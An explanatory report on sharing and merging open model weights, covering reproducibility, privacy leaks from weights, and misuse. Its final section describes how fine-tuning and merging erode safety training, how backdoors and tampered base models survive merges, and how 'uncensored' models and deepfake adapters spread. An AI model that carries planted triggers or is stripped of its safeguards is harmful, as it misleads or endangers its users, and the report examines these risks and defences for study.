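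People who run a model on their own hardware can decide whether exact repeatability is worth the drawbacks. Customers of a proprietary service usually can't control how their requests are batched or which chip runs them, and they may lose other controls. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the newest version of its API.

Quantisation causes a different problem because it changes the weights. A 4-bit copy of a model may give different answers from the 16-bit original even on the same hardware, so researchers need to record which file they used as well as the model's name. For many studies, exact repetition matters less than a stable average. Yuan and colleagues recommend running a model several times with some randomness and reporting the mean and the spread, if resources allow.

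### Rebuilding a merge

Merging is usually easier to repeat than training. A simple merge involves no random choices, so the same parent files, recipe and software version should give the same weights. Kandpal and colleagues note that different machines and software libraries can introduce tiny rounding differences, but these rarely affect what a model does. DARE drops changes at random, so its recipe must also include the random seed.

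This invented recipe for mergekit, the merging tool, combines a medical model with an Italian one by task arithmetic:

```yaml
merge_method: task_arithmetic
base_model: lab/base-7b
models:
  - model: anna/medical-7b
    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
  - model: ben/italian-7b
    parameters:
      weight: 0.5
dtype: bfloat16
```

Suppose a particular weight is 1.00 in the base, 1.40 in the medical model and 1.20 in the Italian one. The merged value is the base plus half of each difference:

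1.00 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 1.30

If Anna deletes her model, the program stops with an error, and nobody can rebuild the merge without a saved copy. If she uploads a new version under the same name, the program still runs. Suppose the weight in her new version is 0.90. The merged value is now

1.00 + 0.5 × (−0.10) + 0.5 × 0.20 = 1.05

If a parent model's files change but its name doesn't, the same merge recipe produces a different model without warning. Undated names for proprietary models cause much the same problem, and the solution is similar. Hugging Face gives every version of a model's files its own identifier, which the recipe can specify. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, would also reveal that a file had changed. Neither can bring back a deleted parent, so a community that wants its merges to stay reproducible has to keep copies of the parents.

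Someone who has the merged weights can rerun the model without the parent models. They need the parents to confirm that the published recipe is accurate, or to make a new version that leaves one of them out. Rebuilding a parent would be harder, because it means repeating the fine-tuning, and many uploads don't include the data.

#### Keeping the history with Git-Theta

Git-Theta, the version-control system that Raffel and colleagues built for weights, keeps a model's earlier versions together with the current one. It extends Git, which most programmers use to track changes to code. Git's usual add-on for large files, Git LFS, treats a model as one file and stores a complete new copy after any change. Git-Theta instead tracks each parameter group, typically one grid or list of weights, separately.

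For each group of weights, Git-Theta keeps a small text file that records the group's shape, its number format, the type of change, where its values are stored, and a fingerprint of those values. The fingerprint tolerates small rounding differences, so Git-Theta doesn't treat them as changes. If a group hasn't changed, Git-Theta points to the earlier copy. For a LoRA adapter, it stores only the two thin matrices, and for changes to a few scattered weights, it stores their positions and new values. To load the current version, it works back through the history and applies the changes in order.

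When two contributors have changed the same group, Git-Theta lets the user keep either version, average the two, or return to their last common version. The 2023 release did not include more advanced methods such as Fisher merging, though users could add their own.

Kandpal and colleagues tested the system on T0, a language model with 3 billion weights. They trained an adapter on one task, fine-tuned two separate branches on other tasks, averaged the branches and then removed some unused weights:

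| Step | Git LFS | Git-Theta |
|---|---|---|
| Add the original model | 11.4 GB | 9.6 GB |
| Train an adapter | 11.4 GB | 0.27 GB |
| Fine-tune the first branch | 11.4 GB | 10.62 GB |
| Fine-tune the second branch | 11.4 GB | 10.4 GB |
| Average the branches | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB |
| Remove unused weights | 11.4 GB | 0.00001 GB |

The reported totals are 57.0 GB for Git LFS and 41.5 GB for Git-Theta, a saving of 27 percent. But six versions of 11.4 GB each come to 68.4 GB, which would make the saving 39 percent. Either way, most of the saving comes from the two steps that changed only a small part of the model. When fine-tuning changed every weight, Git-Theta saved a little space through compression. It was also slower, taking more than 14 minutes to add the original model, compared with under two and a half for Git LFS.

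Git-Theta keeps the parents of a merge in the project's history, so a contributor can't accidentally break the recipe by replacing a file elsewhere. This works only if people develop the model inside the shared project or, when merging unrelated uploads, first copy all the parents into it.

### Retraining the base

A researcher might want to retrain a base model to find out whether a particular dataset caused a bias, or whether a new training method really was responsible for an improvement. For most open-weight models this is impossible, because the developer hasn't released the data. Three fully open projects from 2025 show what a more complete release involves:

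| Project | Largest or main model | Training text, in tokens | Approximate number of calculations | Materials for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, from Ai2 | 32 billion weights | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Data, code and saved weights from each stage |
| Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative | 70 billion weights | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Code, saved weights and scripts for rebuilding the data |
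| Marin, a project led from Stanford | 8 billion weights | 12.7 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | Data, code and a public record of experiments, including failures |

The calculation counts use the earlier rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token. Ai2 put the cost of Olmo 3 at about $2.75 million, which covers only the hire of 1,024 H100 chips for 56 days at $2 per chip per hour. That is less than half the estimated $6 million for Meta's Llama 2 family, but still far more than most research groups could spend to check someone else's result.

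Fully open models have done reasonably well against open-weight models of similar size. In its developers' tests, Marin 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B on 14 of 19 benchmarks. Apertus 70B averaged 67.5 percent on a set of general tests, compared with 67.3 for Llama 3.1 70B and 69.8 for the slightly larger Qwen2.5 72B. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 came close to Qwen3 32B after training on about a sixth as much text. Openness therefore doesn't seem to reduce performance much at these sizes. But the largest open-weight model that Chinese developers released in the first seven months of 2026 has about 40 times as many weights as Apertus 70B, and none of these projects has attempted that scale.

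Even with all the materials, retraining is unlikely to produce the same weights, because rounding differences build up over a long run. A fair test is whether the new model behaves like the old one. Researchers with less money can use a project's saved weights to repeat only one stage, or follow the same method with a much smaller model.

In some fields, many researchers don't even publish the weights. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 152 papers about models that analyse satellite images, for purposes such as mapping crops and floods, and found that 39 percent released no weights. Nearly half of those papers (19 percent of the total) released code, so anyone who wanted to use the model would have to retrain it. Retraining wastes computing power and might not reproduce the model that the paper tested.

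Corley and colleagues also found 252 cases where at least two papers reported results for the same model on the same test with apparently the same method. The results usually agreed closely, but in 47 cases they differed by at least five points. On a test of mapping cashew plantations, one paper reported a score of 30.1 for the model CROMA and another reported 62.2. The papers don't describe their methods in enough detail to explain the gap. Publishing weights would let other researchers run such a test, but they would also need the evaluation code and settings behind each score to find out why two scores disagree.

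## Privacy: sharing weights instead of data

Publishing a model's weights lets other people check the model, but may also let them learn about the people whose data trained it. Advocates of shared weights claim that people can run a model on their own computer without sending their questions to a company, which is largely right. They also claim that people can publish fine-tuned weights while keeping the training data to themselves. This claim is weaker, because weights can reveal a good deal about the data even if the data never leaves its owner's computer.

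### Running a model locally or through a service

A proprietary provider's terms determine what happens to its customers' prompts. Under terms from 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default. OpenAI may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out. Anthropic asks personal users whether it may train on their conversations, and keeps them for up to five years if they agree and about 30 days if they don't. OpenAI normally keeps business customers' requests for up to 30 days to check for abuse, though some can arrange for it to keep nothing.

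A provider can't always keep these promises. In May 2025, a court hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had asked it to delete. The order applied to new conversations until late September.

People who run a model on their own hardware don't depend on such promises, but they still have to check the software around the model, which may search the web or send usage reports to its maker. Most people who use the largest open-weight models have to rent computers or use a hosting service, so their prompts still go to another company. A small model on a laptop offers much better privacy, but someone who needs strict privacy and the best available model may not be able to afford both.

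### Training together without pooling data

The standard way to train a shared model on private data is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced in 2017. A coordinator sends the current model to every participant. Each participant trains it on their own data and returns the weights, and the coordinator averages them in proportion to how much data each participant has:

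θ(new) = (n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂ + … + nₖθₖ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of training examples participant i has, and θᵢ is the set of weights they return. Suppose three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records, and they return values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 for a particular weight. The new value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. The coordinator then sends out the new model and the process repeats. ColD Fusion uses the same calculation but counts every contributor equally.

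Hospitals usually do this in a closed group. They know who the other members are, they can sign contracts, and only the coordinator receives each hospital's weights. Encryption can let the coordinator calculate the average without seeing any one hospital's contribution. But if only two hospitals take part and they count equally, hospital A can still work out hospital B's weights from the average, because θ(B) = 2θ(new) − θ(A).

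A contributor to a model hub gives up most of this protection. Strangers can download the contributor's weights before they are averaged with anyone else's and keep them permanently. They can also apply privacy attacks that didn't exist when the contributor uploaded the model.

### How weights reveal training data

Language models sometimes memorise passages from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr, Raffel and colleagues used only queries to get GPT-2 to output a real person's name, email address, phone number, fax number and physical address.

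An attacker can also work out whether a particular record was in the training data without extracting any text, which is called membership inference. If a clinic fine-tunes a model on notes about patients with HIV, confirming that someone's note was in the dataset reveals their diagnosis.

The simplest test is whether the model finds a passage unusually predictable, but some passages are predictable to any model. An attacker can correct for this by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base, which is easy if the base is public. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, look only at the tokens that the fine-tuned model would have guessed wrong. They add up how much fine-tuning raised the log-probabilities of the correct tokens (P) and how much it lowered them (N), then calculate

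EZ = P / N

A high ratio suggests that the model trained on the passage, because training raises the probability of the exact words even when they don't become the model's first guess. The test runs each model once and requires no training.

The table shows how many of 10,000 training passages the test identified when the researchers allowed it to wrongly flag 1 percent of passages that weren't in the training data. The passages came from news articles.

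| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | LoRA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | 82.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion weights | 98.6 | 7.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 99.0 | 17.6 |

Sharing a LoRA adapter therefore exposes much less than sharing a fully fine-tuned model, but the difference shrinks in larger models. It also depends on the data. On another collection of news, the test identified 46.7 percent of the passages used to train a LoRA adapter for Llama 2. Ilić and colleagues tried only one LoRA configuration, so a larger adapter could leak more.

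Even at these rates, an attacker can't be sure about any one person. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people are in a dataset and the attacker tests all 10,000 against the fully fine-tuned Llama 2. The test flags 99 members, but it also flags 1 percent of the other 9,900 people, which is another 99, so half the accusations would be wrong. With a stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of non-members, the test still finds 98 members, with about 10 false alarms.

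Attacks are also improving quickly. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, the previous best method identified 17.5 percent of the training passages, and a newer one identified 66.3 percent. A contributor who tested a model with the older method, thought the risk acceptable and released the weights could not take back the copies after the newer method appeared.

### Whether merging hides the data

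Merging can weaken memorisation. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on news articles, giving each copy 2,000 articles of its own and 1,000 shared by all three. They scored memorisation by comparing the likelihood that each model and the original GPT-2 assigned to the articles. The original scores 1, and a lower score means more memorisation.

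| Model | Articles only one copy saw | Articles all three copies saw |
|---|---|---|
| The copy that trained on them | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Average of the three copies | about 0.66 | 0.24 |
| One model trained on everything | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Averaging removed much of the memorisation of articles that only one copy had seen, but almost none of the memorisation of shared articles. This would be a problem for a patient with records at several hospitals. The models trained on the articles ten times and ended up worse than the original GPT-2 at predicting new ones, so they memorised more than a careful contributor's model would. Zaman and colleagues tested only plain averaging of small models. Methods such as TIES, which try to preserve more of what each model learned, might preserve more memorised text too.

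The privacy benefit also disappears if contributors publish their own models, since an attacker can test those instead of the merged model. Merging therefore protects privacy better in a closed group, where outsiders don't see the individual models, than in the public recycling that Ramé and colleagues proposed.

Some traces of the training data can survive merging. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) merged adapters trained on subjects such as art and geography, then tried to tell which subjects a merged model had learned. Given one passage from a subject it had trained on and one from a subject it hadn't, their test picked the right passage about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is weak evidence about personal records, because the test identified subjects, not individual documents. The merged models also answered only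 about 1 percent of the test questions correctly, so they may not have learned much that could be revealed.

A dishonest contributor can make the leakage worse. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a malicious model that, when merged with others, makes the resulting model leak private data. Maintainers who accept models from strangers could therefore expose their honest contributors' data.

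### Differential privacy and what it costs

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect a trained model. If the model would have turned out almost the same without a person's record, nobody can learn much about that record from the model. In the usual method, the training program calculates how each example would change the weights, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total before updating the model.

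To define it exactly, let A be the training procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ by one record, and S any set of models that training could produce. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases where the main guarantee fails. The definition also limits membership inference. If S is the set of models that would lead an attacker to say "this record was in the data", the left side is the chance of a correct detection and the right side contains the chance of a false alarm. An attacker who accepts 1 percent false alarms can therefore detect at most about e^ε percent of members, which is 2.7 percent at ε = 1 and 54.6 percent at ε = 4. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually detect fewer.

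Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability*, measured how much this protection reduces the accuracy of merged models. They privately fine-tuned a version of CLIP on eight image tasks and RoBERTa-Large on eight language tasks, then merged each set of eight models with TIES.

| ε | Most members an attacker could detect with 1% false alarms (%) | Merged image model's accuracy (%) | Merged language model's average score |
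|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 46.1 | 64.6 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 52.8 | 68.3 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 57.5 | 74.3 |
| 8 | Nearly 100 | 62.0 | 76.3 |

Part of the loss comes from merging, which lowers accuracy even without privacy protection. Yadav and colleagues' unprotected image models of the same size averaged 90.5 percent separately and 73.6 percent after a TIES merge. With privacy protection at ε = 4, Liu and colleagues got 79.7 and 57.5 percent. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their models differently, but privacy protection seems to reduce accuracy both before and during merging.

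Liu and colleagues explain this with the basin picture. Noise tends to leave each private model further from the base model and in a narrower basin, so their average is more likely to land where loss is high. They changed the training to favour wide basins and pull each model back towards the base. At ε = 4, this raised the merged image model's score from 57.5 to 62.1 percent and the merged language model's from 74.3 to 76.5 percent.

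Private fine-tuning also lowers scores without merging. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), one score for a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights fell from 0.926 to 0.871 at ε = 3, and another fell from 0.977 to 0.848. Relaxing ε to 8 recovered little of the loss. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports that GPT-2's accuracy on four sets of medical questions was 7.2 to 32.5 percent lower after private fine-tuning on clinical text than after ordinary fine-tuning. For a small Qwen3 model, the base model beat both fine-tuned versions on all four sets, so a contributor should first check whether fine-tuning helps.

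The loss from adding noise is likely to be greatest for contributors with little data. The training program adds noise once per batch, so a larger batch spreads it over more examples. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) advises using large datasets and large batches, and its experiments used batches of 4,096 examples. Liu and colleagues used batches of 16, which may have made their losses larger than necessary. A hospital with a few hundred records of a rare disease has too little data to use such large batches.

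The guarantee also normally covers one record, not one person. If a patient has five records in the dataset, a model trained at ε = 1 protects that patient only at ε = 5. Merging private models doesn't weaken the guarantee if each record appears in only one contributor's data. If two contributors train on the same record, their ε values add.

### Tampered base models

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the base model. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that someone who tampers with a base model before releasing it can later reconstruct individual examples that other people used to fine-tune it. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper with the same main title, found that membership inference also works much better on models fine-tuned from a tampered base.

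Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) later extended this to current language models in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. They tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 32 billion weights. They recovered up to 76.3 percent of the users' questions word for word from a model that someone else had fine-tuned on 5,000 private examples, and up to 94.9 percent when they had some prior knowledge of the data. They only needed to send queries to the fine-tuned model. Every defence they tried either worked poorly or made the model much less useful.

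Tampering with the base model also makes a loose differential privacy guarantee (a large ε) more dangerous. Many developers accept a large ε because known attacks fall far short of the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr found that attacks using a tampered base model can come close to that limit, so a developer who doesn't trust the base model should choose an ε that would be acceptable even if an attack reached it.

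A company that fine-tunes a model and lets only its own staff use it is much safer, because outsiders can't query it. The risk is greatest for people who download a stranger's model, train it on their own data and publish the result, as a sharing community asks them to. The stranger might also be someone who republished a well-known model in another format.

### FlexOlmo, the nearest working example

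Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, built a mixture of experts that several organisations can extend without pooling their data. Organisations build the shared model in four steps:

1. Ai2 trains a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of public web text.
2. Each data owner downloads it, freezes it, and adds a copy of its feed-forward layers, which hold most of a transformer's weights. The owner trains only this copy, called an expert, on their private data. The frozen public expert runs alongside it, so the new expert learns to work with the public one.
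3. The owner also trains a short list of numbers, rᵢ, which describes what kind of text the expert is good at. It starts as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents.
4. Ai2 collects the experts and their lists. For a token that the network represents as x, the router gives expert i the score rᵢ · x, and the layer mixes the outputs of the highest-scoring experts.

The frozen public model makes the experts compatible. When Shi and colleagues let each expert train without it, the average score of a four-expert version fell from 46.7 to 38.8. Unlike in federated averaging, owners don't have to work at the same time or exchange updates during training.

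The full version has the public expert and seven others, trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It has 37 billion weights, of which about 20 billion are active for any token. These are the averages over 31 tests:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 42.4 |
| Best specialist alone (mathematics) | 41.8 |
| Best earlier way of combining the specialists | 47.6 |
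| FlexOlmo | 52.4 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 41 percent over the public model, but the averages in its own table imply about 24 percent, which is still strong. In the smaller four-expert version, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while plain weight averaging scored 39.6. A model trained on the combined data scored 51.5 with twice FlexOlmo's computation, and 46.3 with the same computation and half the data. Keeping the datasets separate therefore lowered the score by a few points at most.

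The seven "private" datasets were stand-ins that the researchers collected themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether separate organisations could agree on a common base and schedule. It also didn't use patient records or anything similar.

An owner can withdraw by having the operator delete their expert and its rᵢ. Since training changed nothing else, this removes the data's influence without retraining. When the team removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on most other tasks. Removal may be incomplete if the operator uses an optional final step that tunes the router on public text chosen to resemble each owner's data. That step adjusts all the rᵢ together, so the remaining ones could keep a slight trace of the withdrawn dataset.

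Shi and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could extract training text. They took 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset, gave the model the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90 percent similar to the original.

| Model | Documents extracted (%) |
|---|---|
| Public model that had never seen the data | 0.1 |
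| Mathematics specialist alone | 1.6 |
| FlexOlmo with the mathematics expert | 0.7 |
| Model deliberately overtrained on a small dataset | 60 |

The 0.7 percent is about 70 documents out of 10,000, which might be acceptable for mathematics but not for medical records. The team chose the mathematics data because the expert was trained on it three times, so they expect the other experts to leak less. But someone who has the weights could change the router to rely on one expert, which might bring the rate closer to the specialist's 1.6 percent. The test also didn't cover membership inference, which can succeed when extraction fails. FlexOlmo keeps the documents with their owners, but any formal guarantee about what the weights reveal has to come from differential privacy. Ai2's *Introducing FlexOlmo* (2025) recommends that owners worried about even a small leak use it to train their experts.

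According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), researchers at the University of Southern Denmark and the company Ordbogen have built on the design. They wanted to combine experts from Danish hospitals, universities and public bodies, but the model grew too large as they added experts. Their version, FlexMoRE, replaces most experts with low-rank adapters. In its best configuration, it beat a model with full-size experts while using less than a third of the weights. Experts for reasoning needed larger adapters than experts for factual knowledge. The project's goal is to let people download only the languages and subjects they need.

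*FlexMoRE* (2026) allows an adapter to build on any full-size expert, although its experiments attach every adapter to the public one. If one hospital's adapter instead depended on another hospital's expert, withdrawing that expert would break the adapter too.

### Deleting data after release

European data protection law gives people a right, in some circumstances, to have an organisation erase their personal data. Whether this right extends to a model depends on whether its weights count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To treat it as anonymous, its developer has to show that the chance of anyone extracting the data is insignificant. That would be hard for a fully fine-tuned model like the ones Ilić and colleagues tested.

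Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on patients' notes and publishes it, and a patient then asks the hospital to erase her data. The difficulty depends on where the data's influence has spread:

| Where it is | What erasing it would take |
|---|---|
| The hospital's dataset | Deleting her notes |
| The hospital's model | Retraining without her notes, or an approximate method called unlearning |
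| Copies on other people's computers | Finding the owners and persuading them to delete the file |
| A merge that includes the model | Rebuilding it without the hospital's model, if the recipe and other parents still exist |
| A model that someone fine-tuned from the merge | Rebuilding the merge and repeating the fine-tuning |
| A model distilled from the hospital's | Training it again from a different source |

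Unlearning changes a trained model to remove chosen information. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (2025), for example, proposes disrupting what the model memorised and then retraining it to repair the damage. This takes less computation than training a new model from scratch, but it produces a new file and leaves existing copies of the old one unchanged. Releasing the new version could even help people find the deleted information, because anyone with both versions can look for passages that only the older one appears to have memorised.

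Removing a whole contributor is sometimes easier than removing one person. A maintainer who merged models by task arithmetic can subtract the hospital's scaled task vector and get the merge they would have made without it, apart from rounding. This doesn't work after several rounds of ColD Fusion, because later contributors trained on top of the hospital's changes. FlexOlmo makes withdrawal easiest, but only for whoever operates the joined model. Ai2 says owners can deactivate their data "at any time", but it also published FlexOlmo's weights, and people who downloaded them can keep using every expert.

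A proprietary provider can handle this more easily, because it can replace a model for all its customers at once, or block answers about a particular person while it prepares a new version. It may still refuse to retrain a base model that cost millions of dollars, but it knows where the copies are. The hospital has no list of the people it needs to contact, because many people who publish a derivative don't name the model they started from, and some never publish their derivatives at all.

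Under European law, an organisation that has made personal data public must take reasonable steps to tell others that the person wants it erased, but it doesn't have to reach every copy. So the patient could win her case and still have her notes in circulation. Differential privacy would protect her in the copies that the hospital can't reach, but the hospital has to apply it during training, before anyone asks for deletion.

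## Misuse, lost safeguards and harmful contributions

Once people have copied a model, its developer can't remove a dangerous capability from the copies. Criminals can misuse the model. People with harmless aims can weaken its safeguards when they fine-tune or merge it, usually without noticing. A dishonest contributor can hide harmful behaviour in a model and wait for others to merge it into theirs. Lost safeguards and hidden behaviour are particular problems for a community that pools weights, because both can spread as people build on one another's models.

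### Losing safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning

Most developers train their chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud. This safety training adjusts the same weights as any other training, so later fine-tuning can partly undo it.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave the best-known early demonstration that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. They fine-tuned two chat models on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, and gave each model the same 330 harmful requests before and after. The share of clearly harmful answers rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights, and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5. Both models still refused most of the requests.

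This problem isn't limited to open weights, since the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a proprietary model, through OpenAI's service. But OpenAI can add new checks to that service, whereas Meta has no control over what people do with their copies of Llama.

Later studies found the same pattern. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes one that tried to identify which harmless training examples weaken a model's safeguards most. Examples containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats had the largest effect. A developer therefore can't judge the risk by checking a dataset for offensive content, because harmless-looking material such as algebra exercises may also weaken the safeguards.

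*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) brings together several proposed explanations for why fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. Safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, and it depends on a small share of the weights, so a small change to those weights can have a large effect. Models also tend to drift back towards what they learned in pre-training, which used far more data than safety training. Fine-tuning can do extra damage when its examples resemble those used in safety training. Several of these explanations may be true at once.

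The loss of safeguards is hard to measure. The 2025 study found that safety scores could vary widely after trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up, so a single test before and after may mislead. Many people don't test at all. Someone who fine-tunes a model on Italian recipes has little reason to check whether it still refuses to help with fraud, and anyone who builds on that model inherits any loss of safeguards.

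### Losing safeguards in a merge

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues tested several popular merging methods and found that they combined the parent models' expertise but also spread unsafe behaviour from a parent that had lost its safeguards. They propose treating safety as one more skill. The developer generates harmful requests with suitable refusals, and questions about each specialist subject, then chooses how much of each parent to use so that the merged model does well on both.

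Even merging a chat model with its own base can weaken its safeguards, because the base never had safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) blended chat versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 with their base models in varying proportions. As the base's share grew, scores on a test of toxic language fell to roughly the base model's level, between 43 and 60 percent. The blends lost some of the chat model's protection against toxic language but gained no dangerous knowledge, as scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, with Qwen staying between 60 and 62 percent.

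The paper concludes that such a merge adds no new risk for the community, since anyone could already download the base model. This is a good argument about deliberate misuse, because criminals can choose the least restricted version, but it is less convincing about accidents. A school that installs a merged chatbot probably believes it is getting the chat model's safeguards, and pupils could come to harm even though a less safe model was already available.

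Several teams have used merging to restore lost safeguards. The simplest method, from *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), blends a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. In an equal blend, the new model keeps half of every change that fine-tuning made, including the changes that weakened its safeguards. The paper reports better performance on the new task as well as a smaller loss of safety, even though blending also shrinks the changes that taught the model the new task. This fits the earlier finding that most of the changes from fine-tuning hardly matter. The method also needs no safety data, which helps because developers rarely publish the data they used for safety training.

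*Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) presents MergeAlign, which blends two task vectors. One contains the changes that made a base model an expert in a subject, and the other those that made the same base a safe chat model. This made Llama 3 models for medicine and finance much safer, with little or no loss on tests of their subjects. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes SafeMERGE, which merges only selected layers and leaves the rest of the fine-tuned model unchanged.

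These repairs are promising for a single fine-tuned model whose maker wants it to be safe. They help less with a merge of models uploaded by twelve strangers, where the maintainer may not know which parent models have lost their safeguards. The same survey warns that arithmetic that adds safety to a model can also remove it.

### Behaviour that a contributor plants

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For instance, a model that sorts photographs could work normally until a picture includes a certain small sticker, then give the answer the attacker chose. The usual ways of selecting models for a merge offer little protection. The greedy recipe, for example, keeps any model that maintains accuracy on the validation data, and a backdoored model does that as long as the data doesn't contain the trigger.

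Averaging model weights should weaken a backdoor because it dilutes each contributor's changes. Arora, He and colleagues tested this in *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) by merging backdoored language models with others of the same design. The attacks succeeded about 75 percent less often on average, even when the other models weren't entirely clean. This suggests that pooling can protect against a careless or unsophisticated attacker.

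But an attacker who expects a merge can design a backdoor to survive it. *BadMerging* (2024) describes one for image classifiers that survives several merging methods. A single bad contribution was enough to compromise the merged model, and it could also affect tasks that other contributors had supplied. The researchers tried looking for signs of a backdoor in the model, removing suspicious parts of the network, and filtering out suspicious inputs, but none of these defences worked well. One detector flags models with an anomaly score above 2, but the backdoored models averaged about 1.2, both before and after merging.

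If one bad model is enough, the risk grows with the number of models. Suppose a share p of uploads is malicious and a maintainer merges n of them at random. The chance of including at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 percent of uploaded models were malicious, a merge of twelve models would include at least one malicious model about 11 percent of the time. The 1 percent is hypothetical, since nobody knows the true figure. Adding models usually improves accuracy but also raises this risk, so maintainers have to be more careful as a project grows.

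Merging can also produce harmful behaviour that none of the parent models shows. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) describes an attack in which each model refuses harmful requests by itself but the merged model answers them, so a hub that screens uploads one by one would not detect the problem. In tests with nine language models and four merging methods, the merged models gave harmful responses up to 85.4 percent of the time.

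This attack is easier to catch than a backdoor with a trigger, because the merged model fails ordinary safety tests. Maintainers can catch it by testing the final model as well as its parents. Nobody can test for every possible trigger, so the better protection against a backdoor is knowing who made each model. This gives projects with a fixed group of contributors an advantage over those that reuse strangers' uploads. Keeping contributions in separate parts, as FlexOlmo does, makes a malicious one easier to remove, though not easier to find.

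#### What people have found on model hubs

Most known malicious uploads on Hugging Face have nothing to do with merging. Some older file formats for weights can contain code that runs when someone opens the file. Newer formats such as safetensors largely solve this problem by storing only numbers and descriptions of them. Protect AI, a security company that scans the site, reported in April 2025 that it had checked 4.47 million model versions and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, though many of these warnings may be harmless.

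A safe file format doesn't help if the weights themselves produce bad behaviour. In 2023, the company Mithril Security demonstrated this by editing an open language model to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first person on the moon. The edited model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test, and the company uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. The site removed the model, which was harmless. The demonstration shows that someone could upload a tampered model, but not how often this happens. The lack of well-known cases of backdoored weights is only slightly reassuring, since the available detectors missed the backdoors in the BadMerging experiments.

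### Evidence of deliberate misuse

The clearest harm so far comes from image generators. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models, mostly small adapters, that produce pictures of a particular real person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. About 96 percent of the models depicted women, ranging from celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers, and many of the descriptions suggested the models were meant for making sexual images. The figures don't show how many images people made, but even one can seriously harm the person it depicts.

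These adapters depend on the practices that advocates of shared weights recommend. Someone downloads a base model, cheaply trains a small adapter and shares it, and thousands of others can then use it without technical skill. The website Civitai, which hosted most of them, banned models of real people in May 2025. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face.

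#### Models that refuse nothing

People also remove language models' safeguards on purpose and publish the results, which they usually call "uncensored". 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026:

| Type of upload | Number found |
|---|---|
| Original models with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Quantised copies of them | 8,164 |
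| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safeguards | 178 |

Merges make up only about 4 percent of the total. People use them to give a model without safeguards some of the skills of a more capable one, such as stronger reasoning, so criminals can benefit from pooling too.

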